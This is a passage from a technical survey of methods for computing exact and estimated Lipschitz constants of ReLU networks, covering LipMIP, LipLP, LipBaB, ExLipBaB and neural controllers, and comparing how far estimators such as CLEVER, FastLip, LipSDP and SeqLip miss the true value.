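Jordan and Dimakis conclude that a reasonable upper bound can take much less computation than the exact value. The table supports this only for rough bounds. A bound less than twice the true constant takes between a quarter and two fifths of the full time, but stopping at a 10 percent gap saves only 2 percent of the time on the random networks and 15 percent on the trained ones. At that stop, the upper bound exceeds the true constant by almost the whole permitted gap, so the best solution found was already within about 2 percent of the optimum on average. As in the small example, the remaining computation went mostly to proving the upper bound. Running times also vary widely between networks, with standard deviations nearly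 as large as the averages.

### LipLP, the linear relaxation

LipLP performs only the first step of this search. It keeps all of LipMIP's inequalities but drops the requirement that the binary variables be 0 or 1. It solves this relaxation once, without splitting, and returns the optimum as an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so LipLP avoids the exponential search.

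LipLP lets the binary variables take fractional values, so it can combine states that exclude each other. For the original three-neuron network, it returns an l-infinity bound of 3 instead of 2. At the origin it sets a₁ = a₂ = 1 and a₃ = 0, so g₁ = 2 and g₂ = 0. It then sets s₂ = 1/2, which allows t₂ = 1 even though g₂ = 0. FastLip also returns 3.

LipLP can be tighter than FastLip because it retains some of the link between the states and the input. In the shifted network, FastLip bounds the first gradient entry by 2, while the relaxation in the table above gives 1.667. At the origin the third neuron receives 0.5, so the constraint x1 + 0.5 ≤ 1.5a₃ forces a₃ to be at least 1/3. But in the four experiments on the l1 constant that Jordan and Dimakis report, LipLP and FastLip have identical average errors. A NeurIPS reviewer asked what LipLP offers over FastLip, which is much faster and had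 similar errors in the main experiments.

The hardness results for two hidden layers imply that LipLP can't always be tight, and the network F is an example where it isn't. The true constant of F on the box is 0, but at the origin the relaxation allows the first two neurons to be half active, with outputs of 1 each, and the third to be inactive. Then f = 2, which activates the top neuron, and the first gradient entry is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. LipMIP returns 0 because no input activates the top neuron.

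### The Euclidean norm

The l2 constant can't be written exactly as a mixed-integer linear program, because its square is the largest value of g₁² + … + g_d², which is quadratic in the gradient g. We could approximate the length of g by the largest value of p·g over many evenly spread unit vectors p, since p·g is linear in g for each p. As with the earlier search over directions, this is practical only when there are few inputs.

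Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, allow quadratic constraints and a quadratic objective instead. They pass a direction of length at most 1 forward through the network's weight matrices, with the inactive neurons set to 0, rather than computing the gradient backwards, and maximize the squared length of the result. The solver chooses the input, the activation pattern and the direction together. The products of variables in this formulation make each subproblem harder than a linear one.

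They also use a margin ε, requiring each active neuron to receive an input of at least 2ε and each inactive one at most −2ε. This excludes activation patterns that occur only on a kink. With this margin, the optimum is a lower bound on the true constant. With ε = 0, the constraints are the same as LipMIP's and the optimum is an upper bound. For a network in general position, the two bounds are equal once ε is small enough.

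On our box, the l2 optimum for the original three-neuron network is 2 with ε = 0 and 1.414, the correct value, with ε = 0.1. A margin that is too large can make the optimum too small. The function R(x + 1) − R(x − 1) has slope 1 only between −1 and 1. For ε above 0.5, no input in that interval meets the margin, so the program returns 0. The margin version can thus miss small regions, and we usually don't know beforehand how small the relevant region is.

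Their note contains no experiments. The abstract for a later talk, *Mixed-integer quadratic programming formulations for computing the Lipschitz constant of ReLU networks* (Sbihi, Couellan and Jan, 2024), mentions a comparison with existing estimators but gives no results.

### Several outputs

LipMIP also works for networks with several outputs and certain output norms. The size of an output change in a given norm is the largest value of q·(f(x) − f(y)) over all vectors q whose dual norm is at most 1. For a fixed q, the function q·f has a single output, so Jordan and Dimakis make q a variable that the solver optimizes together with the input. The forward pass is unchanged. The backward pass starts with the transposed output matrix times q instead of the fixed vector c, so the last hidden layer needs switch operators too.

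The set of allowed vectors q must be describable by linear constraints, possibly with some binary variables. Jordan and Dimakis call an output norm linear if this holds. The l1 and l-infinity norms are linear because their sets are polytopes. For l1, each entry of q lies between −1 and 1, and for l-infinity, the absolute values of the entries sum to at most 1. The l2 norm is not linear because its set is a Euclidean ball. The input norm must still be l1 or l-infinity.

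Certifying a classifier's prediction through score differences takes one program for each rival class, so 99 programs with 100 classes. The cross-norm, a linear norm designed for classifiers, reduces this to one program. It is the largest absolute value among the scores and the differences between them, so the network's Lipschitz constant in this norm is at least as large as that of every pairwise difference. Dividing the predicted class's smallest lead over a rival by this constant gives a valid radius, which may be smaller than necessary.

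Jordan and Dimakis test a variant that fixes class i, using networks with 8 inputs and 100 classes. The single program takes about 6 seconds on average, compared with 98 seconds for the separate programs, but its average value is 350 instead of 72. The value is larger because a single constant has to cover the most sensitive pair of classes as well as the individual scores. The certified radius would therefore shrink by a factor of almost five.

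### The objection that exact computation cannot scale

Several reviewers objected that LipMIP depends on general-purpose solvers with exponential worst-case running time and that the experiments cover only small networks. One reviewer expected that on most realistic networks the solver would have to stop early, so LipMIP would return only an upper bound. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) lists the "hopelessness of exact computation" among the negative points in the discussion and suggests looking for relaxed methods based on the same ideas.

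Jordan and Dimakis concede that LipMIP is unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers. They argue that an exact method can serve as a reference for other estimators and allows reliable claims about how training affects the Lipschitz constant, which loose bounds can't support. One reviewer who had raised the scaling problem was satisfied with their response, and another recommended LipMIP as an exact reference for small networks.

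LipMIP is convincing as a reference for networks that it can solve. Jordan and Dimakis only express the hope that the errors measured on these networks carry over to larger ones, and the hardness results give no assurance that they do.

The project later moved in the direction the meta-review suggested. According to the public code repository, *LipMIP + ZLip* (revbucket, 2020), ZLip uses much of the same machinery and is an approximate method that appeared at ICML 2021. ZLip handles more kinds of activation function and networks with more outputs, but does not guarantee the exact constant.

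## LipBaB and ExLipBaB, branch and bound over activation patterns

LipMIP leaves the search to a general-purpose solver, so it needs a norm that linear constraints can describe, a bounded region and a network in general position. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) instead uses its own search, which splits the input region by which neurons are active and drops every piece that cannot contain the largest gradient norm. The method computes the exact constant for every lp norm, over a box or over all inputs.

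### How LipBaB bounds and splits

LipBaB keeps a list of subproblems. Each consists of a piece of the input region, described by linear inequalities, and a state (active, inactive or undecided) for every neuron on that piece.

LipBaB first uses symbolic propagation to find the undecided neurons. Symbolic propagation stores a range for each neuron, as LipMIP's interval propagation does, but also a formula in terms of the inputs. An active neuron passes its formula on to the next layer and an inactive one passes on 0. The output of an undecided neuron has no linear formula, so LipBaB replaces it with a new variable that ranges from 0 to the neuron's upper bound.

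The three-neuron network f = R(x1 + x2) + R(x1 − x2) − R(x1) shows when the formulas help.

| Box | Interval propagation | Symbolic propagation | True range of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 from 4 to 6, x2 from −1 to 1 | 0 to 10 | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| x1 from 1 to 2, x2 from 0 to 2 | −1 to 5 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 2 |
| x1 and x2 from −1 to 1 | −1 to 4 | −1 to 4 | 0 to 1 |

In the first box, all three neurons are active, so their formulas add up to x1 and the range is exact. In the second, only the second neuron is undecided. In the third, all three are undecided, and symbolic propagation gives no improvement. For a global constant there is no box to start from, so LipBaB marks every neuron as undecided.

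LipBaB bounds each subproblem much as FastLip does, by running the chain rule with the slope interval [0, 1] for every undecided neuron. This gives a range for every entry of the Jacobian. If U is the matrix of the largest absolute value in each range, the norm of U is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant over the subproblem's piece of the input domain. If no neuron is undecided, the piece lies in a single linear region and LipBaB takes the norm of the actual Jacobian.

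This works for every lp norm because if no entry of a matrix A exceeds the corresponding entry of U in absolute value, then the norm of A is at most the norm of U. To prove this, take a vector x of length 1 that A stretches most, and let |x| be the vector of absolute values of its entries. Then |x| also has length 1, and each entry of U|x| is at least the absolute value of the corresponding entry of Ax. So the bounding step needs only bounds on the absolute values of the entries, and the norm is computed at the end, for one known matrix. LipMIP has to write the norm into the program, which rules out l2.

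For networks with several outputs, even this last step is hard under some pairs of norms, but the difficulty matters little when the network is small. With three outputs measured in l1, for example, we can try all eight combinations of output signs.

To split, LipBaB takes the subproblem with the highest bound and picks an undecided neuron in the earliest layer that has one. All earlier layers are fixed, so the neuron's input is an affine function of the network's input, and each of its two states, active and inactive, corresponds to a single linear inequality. LipBaB uses a linear program to check whether each piece contains any inputs and discards any that is empty. It then goes through the remaining neurons in order, fixing each one that can have only one state on the new piece. It stops at the first neuron that can have both, which it splits next. Every split therefore produces two non-empty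 pieces, and if the region contains p linear regions, the search creates at most 2p − 1 subproblems.

As with LipMIP, the search ends when the upper and lower bounds meet. The upper bound is the highest bound on the list, and the lower bound is the largest norm found on a fully decided piece. The user can also stop the search once the bounds are within a chosen factor of each other. The search always ends because every split decides at least one more neuron.

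### Three splits on the three-neuron network

The gradient of f is (a₁ + a₂ − a₃, a₁ − a₂), where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the states of the neurons. The table shows the search over all inputs. The second column lists the largest absolute values of the two gradient entries, and the last three columns list the resulting bounds for each input norm.

| Subproblem | Largest entries | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
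| Start, nothing decided | 2 and 1 | 2 | 2.236 | 3 |
| Neuron 1 active | 2 and 1 | 2 | 2.236 | 3 |
| Neuron 1 inactive | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.414 | 2 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 active, so 3 is too | 1 and 0 (exact) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 active, 2 inactive | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.414 | 2 |
| Pattern 1,0,1 | 0 and 1 (exact) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pattern 1,0,0 | 1 and 1 (exact) | 1 | 1.414 | 2 |

For l2, the first split is on neuron 1 and leaves the upper bound at 2.236. The second is on neuron 2, in the half where neuron 1 is active. If both neurons are active, x1 must be positive, so the linear program fixes neuron 3 as well and the gradient is (1, 0). The upper bound is now 1.414 and the lower bound is 1. The third split finds the gradient (1, 1), whose length is 1.414, and the search ends. The search never splits the half where neuron 1 is inactive, because no gradient there can be longer than 1.414. It creates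 seven subproblems instead of the eleven that separating all six regions could require. For the l1 constant, two splits give the answer 1, whereas LipMIP returned 2.

Some searches take longer. On the box where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the top neuron of F = R(f − 1.5) is never active, so the constant is 0. LipBaB must visit all six regions and create all eleven subproblems to prove this, because the top neuron stays undecided until every neuron below it is fixed. Until then, LipBaB uses the interval [0, 1] for the top neuron's slope, so the bound stays positive.

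### Pieces without an interior

LipBaB is correct on f because it rejects the pattern 1,1,0. It defines its pieces by strict inequalities, so a fully decided piece contains only inputs at which the network has a gradient, and the method doesn't need to assume general position. But a linear program can't enforce strict inequalities, so an implementation that checks only for a feasible point would accept 1,1,0 at the origin. Such an implementation would return the relaxed constant for any network without biases.

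The margin test for false regions in a mixed-integer program also works here, since the largest margin for the pattern 1,1,0 is 0. If the network has no biases and the region is the whole input space, we can require a margin of 1, because scaling up an input scales everything the neurons receive by the same factor. Sbihi and colleagues prove the same for the margin in their quadratic program.

Bhowmick and colleagues warn that their linear-programming solver, GLPK, may also accept a false pattern in very rare cases, because of its tolerance of 10⁻⁷.

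### ExLipBaB

The usual way to keep a network's Lipschitz constant small is to bound the product of its layer norms. A ReLU network can't represent |x| with a product below 2, although |x| has constant 1. The obvious network, R(x) + R(−x), has two layers of norm √2. GroupSort, an activation that sorts the values in a layer group by group, avoids this problem. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and turns a pair (u, v) into its smaller and larger value. If u = x/√2 and v = −x/√2, then (max(u, v) − min(u, v))/√2 = |x|, and both layers have norm 1.

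Splittgerber therefore extended LipBaB in February 2026 to every network built from continuous piecewise linear parts. In ExLipBaB, each activation function comes with a list of polyhedra on which it is affine, and a split creates one subproblem for each nonempty polyhedron. An undecided ReLU still has two polyhedra. A MaxMin pair also has two, one for each order of u and v. A GroupSort group of four has 24, one for each ordering, and a MaxPool unit, which outputs the largest of its inputs, has one for each input that could be the largest. A learned spline has one for each of its pieces.

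The Jacobian bound carries over but becomes looser. For an undecided pair, each output might be u or v, so the bound gives each output a weight between 0 and 1 on each input. The sum of the two outputs is always u + v, with gradient (1, 1), but the bound allows (2, 2), which is twice as long, until a split determines which input is larger.

The paper describes the polyhedra with "at most" constraints and tests only whether an intersection is empty. Taken literally, this test accepts the activation pattern 1,1,0 at the origin and returns an l2 constant of 2 for the three-neuron network. This coincidence is rare in trained networks with biases, and the margin test would rule it out.

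To check the code, Splittgerber recomputed the l1, l2 and l-infinity Lipschitz constants of the four networks in the LipBaB paper, and all of them matched LipBaB's results to more than ten decimals. The two programs use the same algorithm, so this check would not reveal an error in the method.

### Random gradients as a starting bound

LipBaB starts with a lower bound of 0, while ExLipBaB can start with the largest gradient norm at a set of sampled inputs, which is a valid lower bound as long as none of them lies on a kink. Splittgerber tested this with a grid of five million points, or about four values along each of the 11 input dimensions. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 12 neurons, the grid gave 1.677, close to the true constant of 1.74, and the list of subproblems became much shorter. On a MaxMin network with layers of 24 neurons, it gave 1.629 against a true constant of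 4.23 and removed only one subproblem.

Even the good bound did not reduce the number of iterations, because the search always splits the subproblem with the highest bound. Until the search ends, some subproblem on the list contains the steepest region, and its bound is at least the true constant L. A subproblem with a bound below L is therefore never split, even if it stays on the list. The starting bound saves memory, but it saves time only when the search is allowed to stop early, as soon as the upper bound has fallen to a chosen multiple of the starting bound.

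### Running times of ExLipBaB

Splittgerber trained networks on three small public datasets (abalone shells, wine quality and bike rentals) and computed their l2 constants over all inputs on a desktop with an AMD Ryzen 9 7900X3D processor. The fourth column below gives the upper limit on the number of linear regions, found by applying the formula for few inputs to each layer and multiplying the results. A MaxMin layer has one switching surface per pair of neurons, so it has half as many as a ReLU layer of the same width.

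| Data and hidden layers | Inputs | Activation | Most regions possible | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 16 and 16 | 9 | ReLU | 2.6 billion | 11.21 | 21 s |
| Abalone, 16 and 16 | 9 | MaxMin | 65,536 | 4.49 | 358 s |
| Wine, 12 and 12 | 11 | ReLU | 16.8 million | 1.74 | 37 s |
| Wine, 12 and 12 | 11 | MaxMin | 4,096 | 2.79 | 2.4 s |
| Wine, 24 and 24 | 11 | ReLU | 50 trillion | not found | over 12 h |
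| Wine, 24 and 24 | 11 | MaxMin | 16.8 million | 4.23 | 377 s |
| Bikes, 20, 16 and 8 | 13 | ReLU | 17 trillion | 10,802 | 10.9 h |
| Bikes, 20, 16 and 8 | 13 | MaxMin | 4.2 million | not found | over 24 h |

The number of possible regions predicts the running time poorly. The abalone ReLU network can have about 39,000 times as many regions as its MaxMin counterpart, yet its computation finished 17 times sooner. Much of this is probably due to the quality of the bounds. Before any split, the bound was 36 percent too high for the ReLU network and 99 percent too high for the MaxMin network, so the search could discard far less of the MaxMin network. For the wine network whose computation did not finish, the paper lists 2.62 without stating whether it is the upper or the lower bound. Two other entries in that column exactly match those of the smaller wine network, which looks like a copying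 error.

The effect of the region on running time is clearest for the larger wine network with MaxMin. Each row gives the range allowed for every input.

| Range of each input | l2 constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 3.32 | 5.1 s |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 s |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| −1 to 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
| all inputs | 4.23 | 377 s |

Computing the constant on the smallest box takes about a seventieth of the time of the global computation, and the result is 22 percent lower, so a robustness guarantee for inputs in that box is faster to compute and stronger.

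### Exact constants for neural controllers

Control engineers have computed exact constants for a specific purpose. Model predictive control, with its optimization at every time step, can be too slow for fast systems, so engineers train a ReLU network to imitate the optimal control law. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, ask when the imitation still stabilizes the system. They treat the difference e(x) between the network's action and the optimal one as a disturbance and give two conditions:

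- If the largest error over all allowed states is small enough, the system converges to a small set around its target state, the origin.
- If the Lipschitz constant of e over that set is also below a threshold, the system converges to the origin itself.

The second condition makes sense when e is 0 at the origin. The Lipschitz constant then limits the disturbance to a fixed multiple of the distance from the origin, so the disturbance fades as the system settles.

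Both quantities are optimal values of mixed-integer programs when the norm is l1 or l-infinity. The Jacobian of e is the network's Jacobian minus the control law's Jacobian, and Fabiani and Goulart encode the control law's Jacobian with binary variables too. Close enough to the origin, the control law is linear, so its Jacobian is a fixed matrix and the program is essentially LipMIP with this matrix subtracted from the network's Jacobian. The same technique gives the exact Lipschitz constant of a control law alone, a problem that *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* later proved NP-hard.

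Fabiani and Goulart tested six configurations of two to four masses connected by springs and dampers, with four to eight state variables and up to three control inputs. The networks had 40 to about 70 hidden neurons. Computing the l-infinity constant of e over the small set took from 0.8 seconds to 23 minutes. In four configurations the constant was below the threshold, which proves stability. In the other two it exceeded the threshold, at 1.49 against 0.14 and 0.8 against 0.1. Those two controllers still performed almost exactly like the optimal law in simulation, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

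These values all describe the error, not the controller. A follow-up paper, *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022), uses the same kind of program for systems whose dynamics are known only to lie within a polytope.

### What exact solvers have finished

The table lists the largest networks with published completion times for these methods, along with some smaller ones for comparison. Activations are ReLU unless the first column names another. LipMIP times are averages over many networks or regions.

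| Method | Hidden layers | Inputs and region | Norm | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 20, 20, 20 | 784, l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 | l-infinity | 69 s | Intel i7-9700K, two threads |
| LipMIP | 20, 20, 20 | 784, l1 ball of radius 0.1 | l1 | 4.6 s | same |
| LipMIP | 20, 30 and 20 or 30 | 10, unit cube | l-infinity | 39 s | same |
| LipMIP | 16, 16 | 16, unit cube | l1 | 19 s | same |
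| LipMIP | 40, 40, 40 | 8, l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 | l-infinity, 99 programs | 98 s in total | same |
| LipBaB | 20, 15, 10 | 10, cube of side 0.1 | l2 | 3.4 s | Google Colab |
| LipBaB | 30, 30, 30 | 10, cube of side 0.1 | l1, l2, l-infinity | 56 s, 79 s, 60 s | same |
| ExLipBaB | 20, 16, 8 | 13, all inputs | l2 | 10.9 h | AMD Ryzen 9 7900X3D |
| ExLipBaB, MaxMin | 24, 24 | 11, all inputs | l2 | 377 s | same |
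| Controller programs | 2 or 3 layers, 40 to about 70 neurons in all | 4 to 8, small set around the origin | l-infinity, of the error | 0.8 s to 23 min | Intel i5 laptop |

Jordan and Dimakis give the width of the third network's last layer as 20 in one place and 30 in another. They also varied width and depth systematically in networks with two inputs, but reported only the constants, not the times.

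The networks in the table have at most 120 hidden neurons, but running time depends on more than the number of neurons. The network with 120 neurons needed about a second per program because the region was a small ball in eight dimensions, where many neurons never switch. The global run on 44 neurons took almost 11 hours. Having many inputs doesn't always make a run slow either, as the image networks with 784 inputs took about a minute.

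The table can't show which method is fastest, because none of these papers compares two exact algorithms on the same network, and the hardware and regions differ too much to compare times across papers. LipBaB runs in Python with a free solver, while LipMIP benefits from the commercial solver Gurobi. The only published l2 times in the table are for LipBaB and ExLipBaB.

All of these methods can also stop early with a valid upper bound. On its largest network, LipBaB's first l2 bound was 139.8, about seven times the exact constant of 19.46. After 19 seconds it had a bound of 30.7, which was guaranteed to be within a factor of 2 of the exact constant and was actually 58 percent too high. A guarantee within a factor of 1.5 took 26 seconds, and the exact value took 79. Splittgerber suggests running the search in parallel, and expects that branch and bound will handle only the smallest convolutional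 networks unless it exploits their sparse structure.

### Why the backward pass costs more

A program that verifies a classifier only has to check whether a score can pass a threshold, so it needs no backward pass. Finding a Lipschitz constant takes more computation for three reasons.

First, LipMIP's program is larger than a verifier's. For the image network with 784 inputs and 60 hidden neurons, a verifier needs at most 60 binary variables and 240 inequalities for the neurons, compared with up to 844 and 1,928 for LipMIP.

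Second, and more important, shrinking the region helps a verifier more than it helps a Lipschitz computation. Suppose a neuron's input ranges from −δ to δ. If we let its binary variable take fractional values, the neuron's output can be wrong by at most δ/2, which vanishes as the region shrinks, but its slope can still be anything from 0 to 1, however small δ is. For the three-neuron network on the box where both inputs lie between −0.001 and 0.001, interval propagation shows that f is at most 0.004, so a verifier can confirm that f stays below 0.01 without splitting. Computing the l2 constant on this box still takes the same three splits as before, because the box touches all six regions.

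Third, a verifier can stop as soon as its bound falls below the threshold. A Lipschitz computation can also stop early if we only need to know whether the constant is at most some number. For the three-neuron network, the starting bound of 2.236 already proves that the l2 constant is below 2.3. To find the exact value, the computation has to continue until the upper and lower bounds meet.

Fabiani and Goulart come closest to a direct comparison, since they solve both kinds of program for the same networks. The program for the largest error, which has no backward pass, took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes, longer than the Lipschitz program in every configuration. But it covered a much larger set of states, so the difference in time mainly reflects the size of the sets. Fabiani and Goulart add that computing the Lipschitz constant over a larger set could take much longer.

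In return, one Lipschitz constant applies to every input whose certified ball stays inside the constant's region, whereas a verifier has to run again for each input.

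## How far the estimators miss the true value

Exact solvers finish only on small networks, where we can compare every estimator with the true constant. Jordan and Dimakis did this with LipMIP in 2020, and Splittgerber with ExLipBaB in 2026. Scaman and Virmaux made a similar comparison in 2018 on networks with two inputs, where the gradients on a fine grid closely approximate the exact constant. The measured errors range from under 1 percent to a factor of over a thousand, and they depend as much on the network and the region as on the estimator.

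### The estimators

Two of the estimators sample inputs. The random-gradient method computes the gradient norm at 1,000 random points in the region and returns the largest, which is a lower bound unless one of the points lies on a kink. CLEVER computes 512,000 gradient norms in 500 batches, takes the largest from each batch, fits a probability distribution with a finite upper end to these 500 maxima, and returns the fitted upper end. This extrapolates beyond the sampled values, so the result can be too low or too high.

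FastLip (interval arithmetic) and LipLP (the linear relaxation of LipMIP) return upper bounds for the region.

The other estimators bound the l2 constant over all inputs. AutoLip, which Scaman and Virmaux introduced, combines the Lipschitz constants of a program's operations by the chain rule. For an ordinary ReLU network, this gives the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices. SeqLip, from the same paper, tightens this product. It divides the network into one factor per hidden layer, splits each inner weight matrix's singular values between the two neighbouring factors, and looks for the on/off states that maximize each factor. It can try all the states for layers of up to 20 neurons. For wider layers it uses a greedy search, which came within 1 percent of the maximum wherever Scaman and Virmaux could check. LipSDP, which *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants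 for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced, combines inequalities about the neurons in a semidefinite program.

### Errors measured with LipMIP

Jordan and Dimakis measured l-infinity constants in two settings. In the first, they trained 20 networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons to tell handwritten 1s from 7s in the MNIST dataset, and measured each network's constant on 20 randomly centred l-infinity balls of radius 0.1. In the second, they trained 20 networks with 10 inputs and 70 hidden neurons (80 according to the appendix) on synthetic data with two classes, and measured the constant over the whole unit cube. The table gives the average error relative to LipMIP's exact value, so +100% means twice the true constant.

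| Estimator | MNIST: error | MNIST: time | Synthetic: error | Synthetic: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random gradients | −42% | 0.33 s | −33% | 0.30 s |
| CLEVER | −37% | 20.6 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | 0 | 69.2 s | 0 | 38.8 s |
| LipLP | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| FastLip | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | +114% | 20.6 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| SeqLip | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% | 0.02 s |
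| Product of layer norms | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |

On MNIST, CLEVER computes 512 times as many gradients as the random-gradient method and gains only five percentage points. A random point in the ball changes each of the 784 pixels independently, and these changes mostly cancel in a neuron's weighted sum. For a first-layer neuron with normally distributed weights, the largest change in this sum the ball allows is about 39 times the standard deviation over random points. An adversary can therefore switch on or off many neurons that random points almost never switch. Fitting a distribution to the sampled maxima doesn't help if no sample comes near the steepest region.

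On the synthetic data CLEVER overestimates the Lipschitz constant, whereas on MNIST it underestimates it. A likely reason for the overestimate is that the fitted distribution is continuous, while the gradient norm of a ReLU network takes only finitely many values, so the fitted upper end can lie above the largest of them. A robustness guarantee based on CLEVER's value would have claimed a radius that is too large on MNIST and needlessly small on the synthetic data, and the user would have had no way to tell which error had occurred.

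FastLip's error is six times larger on the synthetic data than on MNIST. Interval arithmetic can determine whether many neurons are active or inactive over the small ball used for MNIST, but probably only a few over the whole cube used for the synthetic data. LipSDP and SeqLip ignore the region, and they do better on the cube, where the local constant is presumably closer to the global one. FastLip is more accurate than LipSDP on MNIST, but on the synthetic data its bound is 3.5 times as large. On MNIST, LipLP reduces FastLip's error from 63 to 39 percent but takes about 100 times as long. On the synthetic data, it barely improves on FastLip.

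### Bounds in the wrong norm

LipSDP, SeqLip and the product method give upper bounds on the l2 constant, but the table compares them with the l-infinity constant. Jordan and Dimakis convert the bounds by multiplying them by √n, where n is the number of inputs. This factor is 28 for the images and 3.16 for the synthetic data. The converted bounds are still valid because the l1 norm of a gradient is at most √n times its l2 norm. These two quantities are equal only if all the gradient's entries have the same absolute value.

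In the three-neuron network from the first section, the steepest gradient is (1, 1), so multiplying the l2 constant of 1.414 by √2 gives exactly the l-infinity constant, 2. If a gradient's entries are normally distributed, the converted bound is about 25 percent too large. If the gradient is spread evenly over only 200 of the 784 pixels, the bound is about twice the true constant. A gradient concentrated like this is plausible for MNIST, because the images have blank borders and Jordan and Dimakis trained with a penalty that pushes weights towards 0.

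A further mismatch is that the three bounds hold for all inputs, while the exact values cover only the chosen region. Apart from the small error of its greedy search, SeqLip's bound is at least the global l2 constant, so the two mismatches together can account for at most SeqLip's entire error, a factor of 2.2 on MNIST and 2.0 on the synthetic data. The product bound is 3.1 times the true value on MNIST and 11 times on the synthetic data, so its own looseness is at least a factor of roughly 1.4 and 5.5, respectively. The mismatches could explain almost none or nearly all of the error of SeqLip and LipSDP.

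Jordan and Dimakis multiply l2 bounds by √n to get bounds on the l1 constant, which is a mistake. The l1 constant measures gradients by their largest entry, which never exceeds their Euclidean length, so an l2 bound is already a valid l1 bound. The next table gives their errors for the l1 constant before and after we divide out √n.

| Networks and region | FastLip | LipSDP, published | LipSDP, without √n | SeqLip, published | SeqLip, without √n |
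|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 16 inputs, unit cube | +168% | +560% | +65% | +773% | +118% |
| Synthetic, 10 inputs, unit cube | +157% | +432% | +68% | +675% | +145% |
| MNIST, l1 ball of radius 0.1 | +43% | +16,147% | +480% | +16,560% | +495% |
| MNIST, l1 ball of radius 0.2 | +33% | +14,527% | +422% | +14,918% | +436% |

After the correction, LipSDP and SeqLip are more accurate than FastLip on the two cubes, reversing the earlier order, but FastLip remains far more accurate on MNIST. The corrected errors of about 500 percent still include the conversion from l2 to l1, which can contribute a factor of up to 28 when a gradient has many entries of similar size.

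### When LipSDP falls below the truth

LipSDP has a more serious problem in these tables, because Jordan and Dimakis used its most accurate variant, LipSDP-Network, which does not give a valid upper bound.

LipSDP compares two inputs. Suppose that between them the value a neuron receives changes by z and its output changes by v. The slope of a ReLU is between 0 and 1, so v lies between 0 and z, and v(z − v) ≥ 0. LipSDP multiplies each of these inequalities by a nonnegative weight, adds them up, and looks for the smallest L for which the sum proves that the output changes by at most L times the distance between the inputs. LipSDP-Neuron has one weight per neuron. LipSDP-Network also includes an inequality for every pair of neurons, which says that the differences between the two neurons obey the same rule:

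(v₁ − v₂)·((z₁ − z₂) − (v₁ − v₂)) ≥ 0.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that this inequality is false. The network R(x + 1) − R(x − 1) is a counterexample. Between x = −1 and x = 1, both neurons' inputs rise by 2, so z₁ − z₂ = 0. The first neuron's output rises by 2 and the second's stays at 0, so v₁ − v₂ = 2 and the left side is 2·(0 − 2) = −4. The two neurons' inputs always change equally, so the inequality implies that their outputs do too, which would make the network constant. LipSDP-Network accepts any bound for this network, however close to 0, although the true constant is 1. Pauli and colleagues' own example is a network of two tanh neurons that imitates a cosine. Its constant is close to 1, and LipSDP-Network again accepts arbitrarily small bounds.

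The variants without the pair inequalities remain valid, as *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) also notes. LipSDP-Network fell below the true value on two of Splittgerber's networks, but we can't tell from the averages whether it did so on any of Jordan and Dimakis's.

### Exact l2 constants from ExLipBaB

Splittgerber's comparison avoids the mismatches because the estimates and the exact values are all global l2 constants. The networks are those in the previous section's running-time table, plus small networks that learned |x| from data. For the |x| networks, the table here gives averages over 20 training runs. The "intervals" column gives the bound that ExLipBaB computes before its first split.

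| Network | Exact | Product | Intervals | LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, ReLU | 11.21 | +27% | +36% | +0.1% (Network) |
| Wine, 12 and 12, ReLU | 1.74 | +237% | +175% | +6% (Neuron), −25% (Network) |
| Bikes, ReLU | 10,802 | +186% | +93% | −45% (Network) |
| Learned \|x\|, ReLU | 1.15 | +171% | not given | +41% (Network) |
| Abalone, MaxMin | 4.49 | +132% | +99% | +97% |
| Wine, 12 and 12, MaxMin | 2.79 | +35% | +297% | +3% |
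| Wine, 24 and 24, MaxMin | 4.23 | +44% | +498% | +11% |
| Learned \|x\|, MaxMin | 1.01 | +60% | not given | +29% |

For the bike network, LipSDP-Network returned 5,895, but the exact constant is 10,802. A robustness radius computed from the lower value would be 83 percent larger than the exact constant justifies. The other two variants did not converge on this network. Splittgerber describes LipSDP-Network's result on the wine network as implausible. The false inequality explains how such a result can arise even if the solver works perfectly. It also makes the nearly exact value on the abalone network weak evidence for the method, since the method could have returned a value that was too low there as well.

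On the small wine network, the valid variant's estimate is only 6 percent above the true value. For MaxMin networks, Splittgerber uses the newest estimator in these comparisons, an extension of LipSDP-Neuron to sorting activations. Its errors range from 3 percent to 97 percent on networks of similar size, so a small error on one network doesn't mean the error will be small on another. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the tightest polynomial-time method, but says it scales much worse than the product bound on deep and wide networks.

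The networks that learned |x| are a useful check because |x| has Lipschitz constant 1. The exact constants of the ReLU networks average 1.15, so they learned a function about as steep as the target. The product averages 3.12, so if we used it alone, we would conclude that the networks were about three times too steep.

### Errors that multiply with depth

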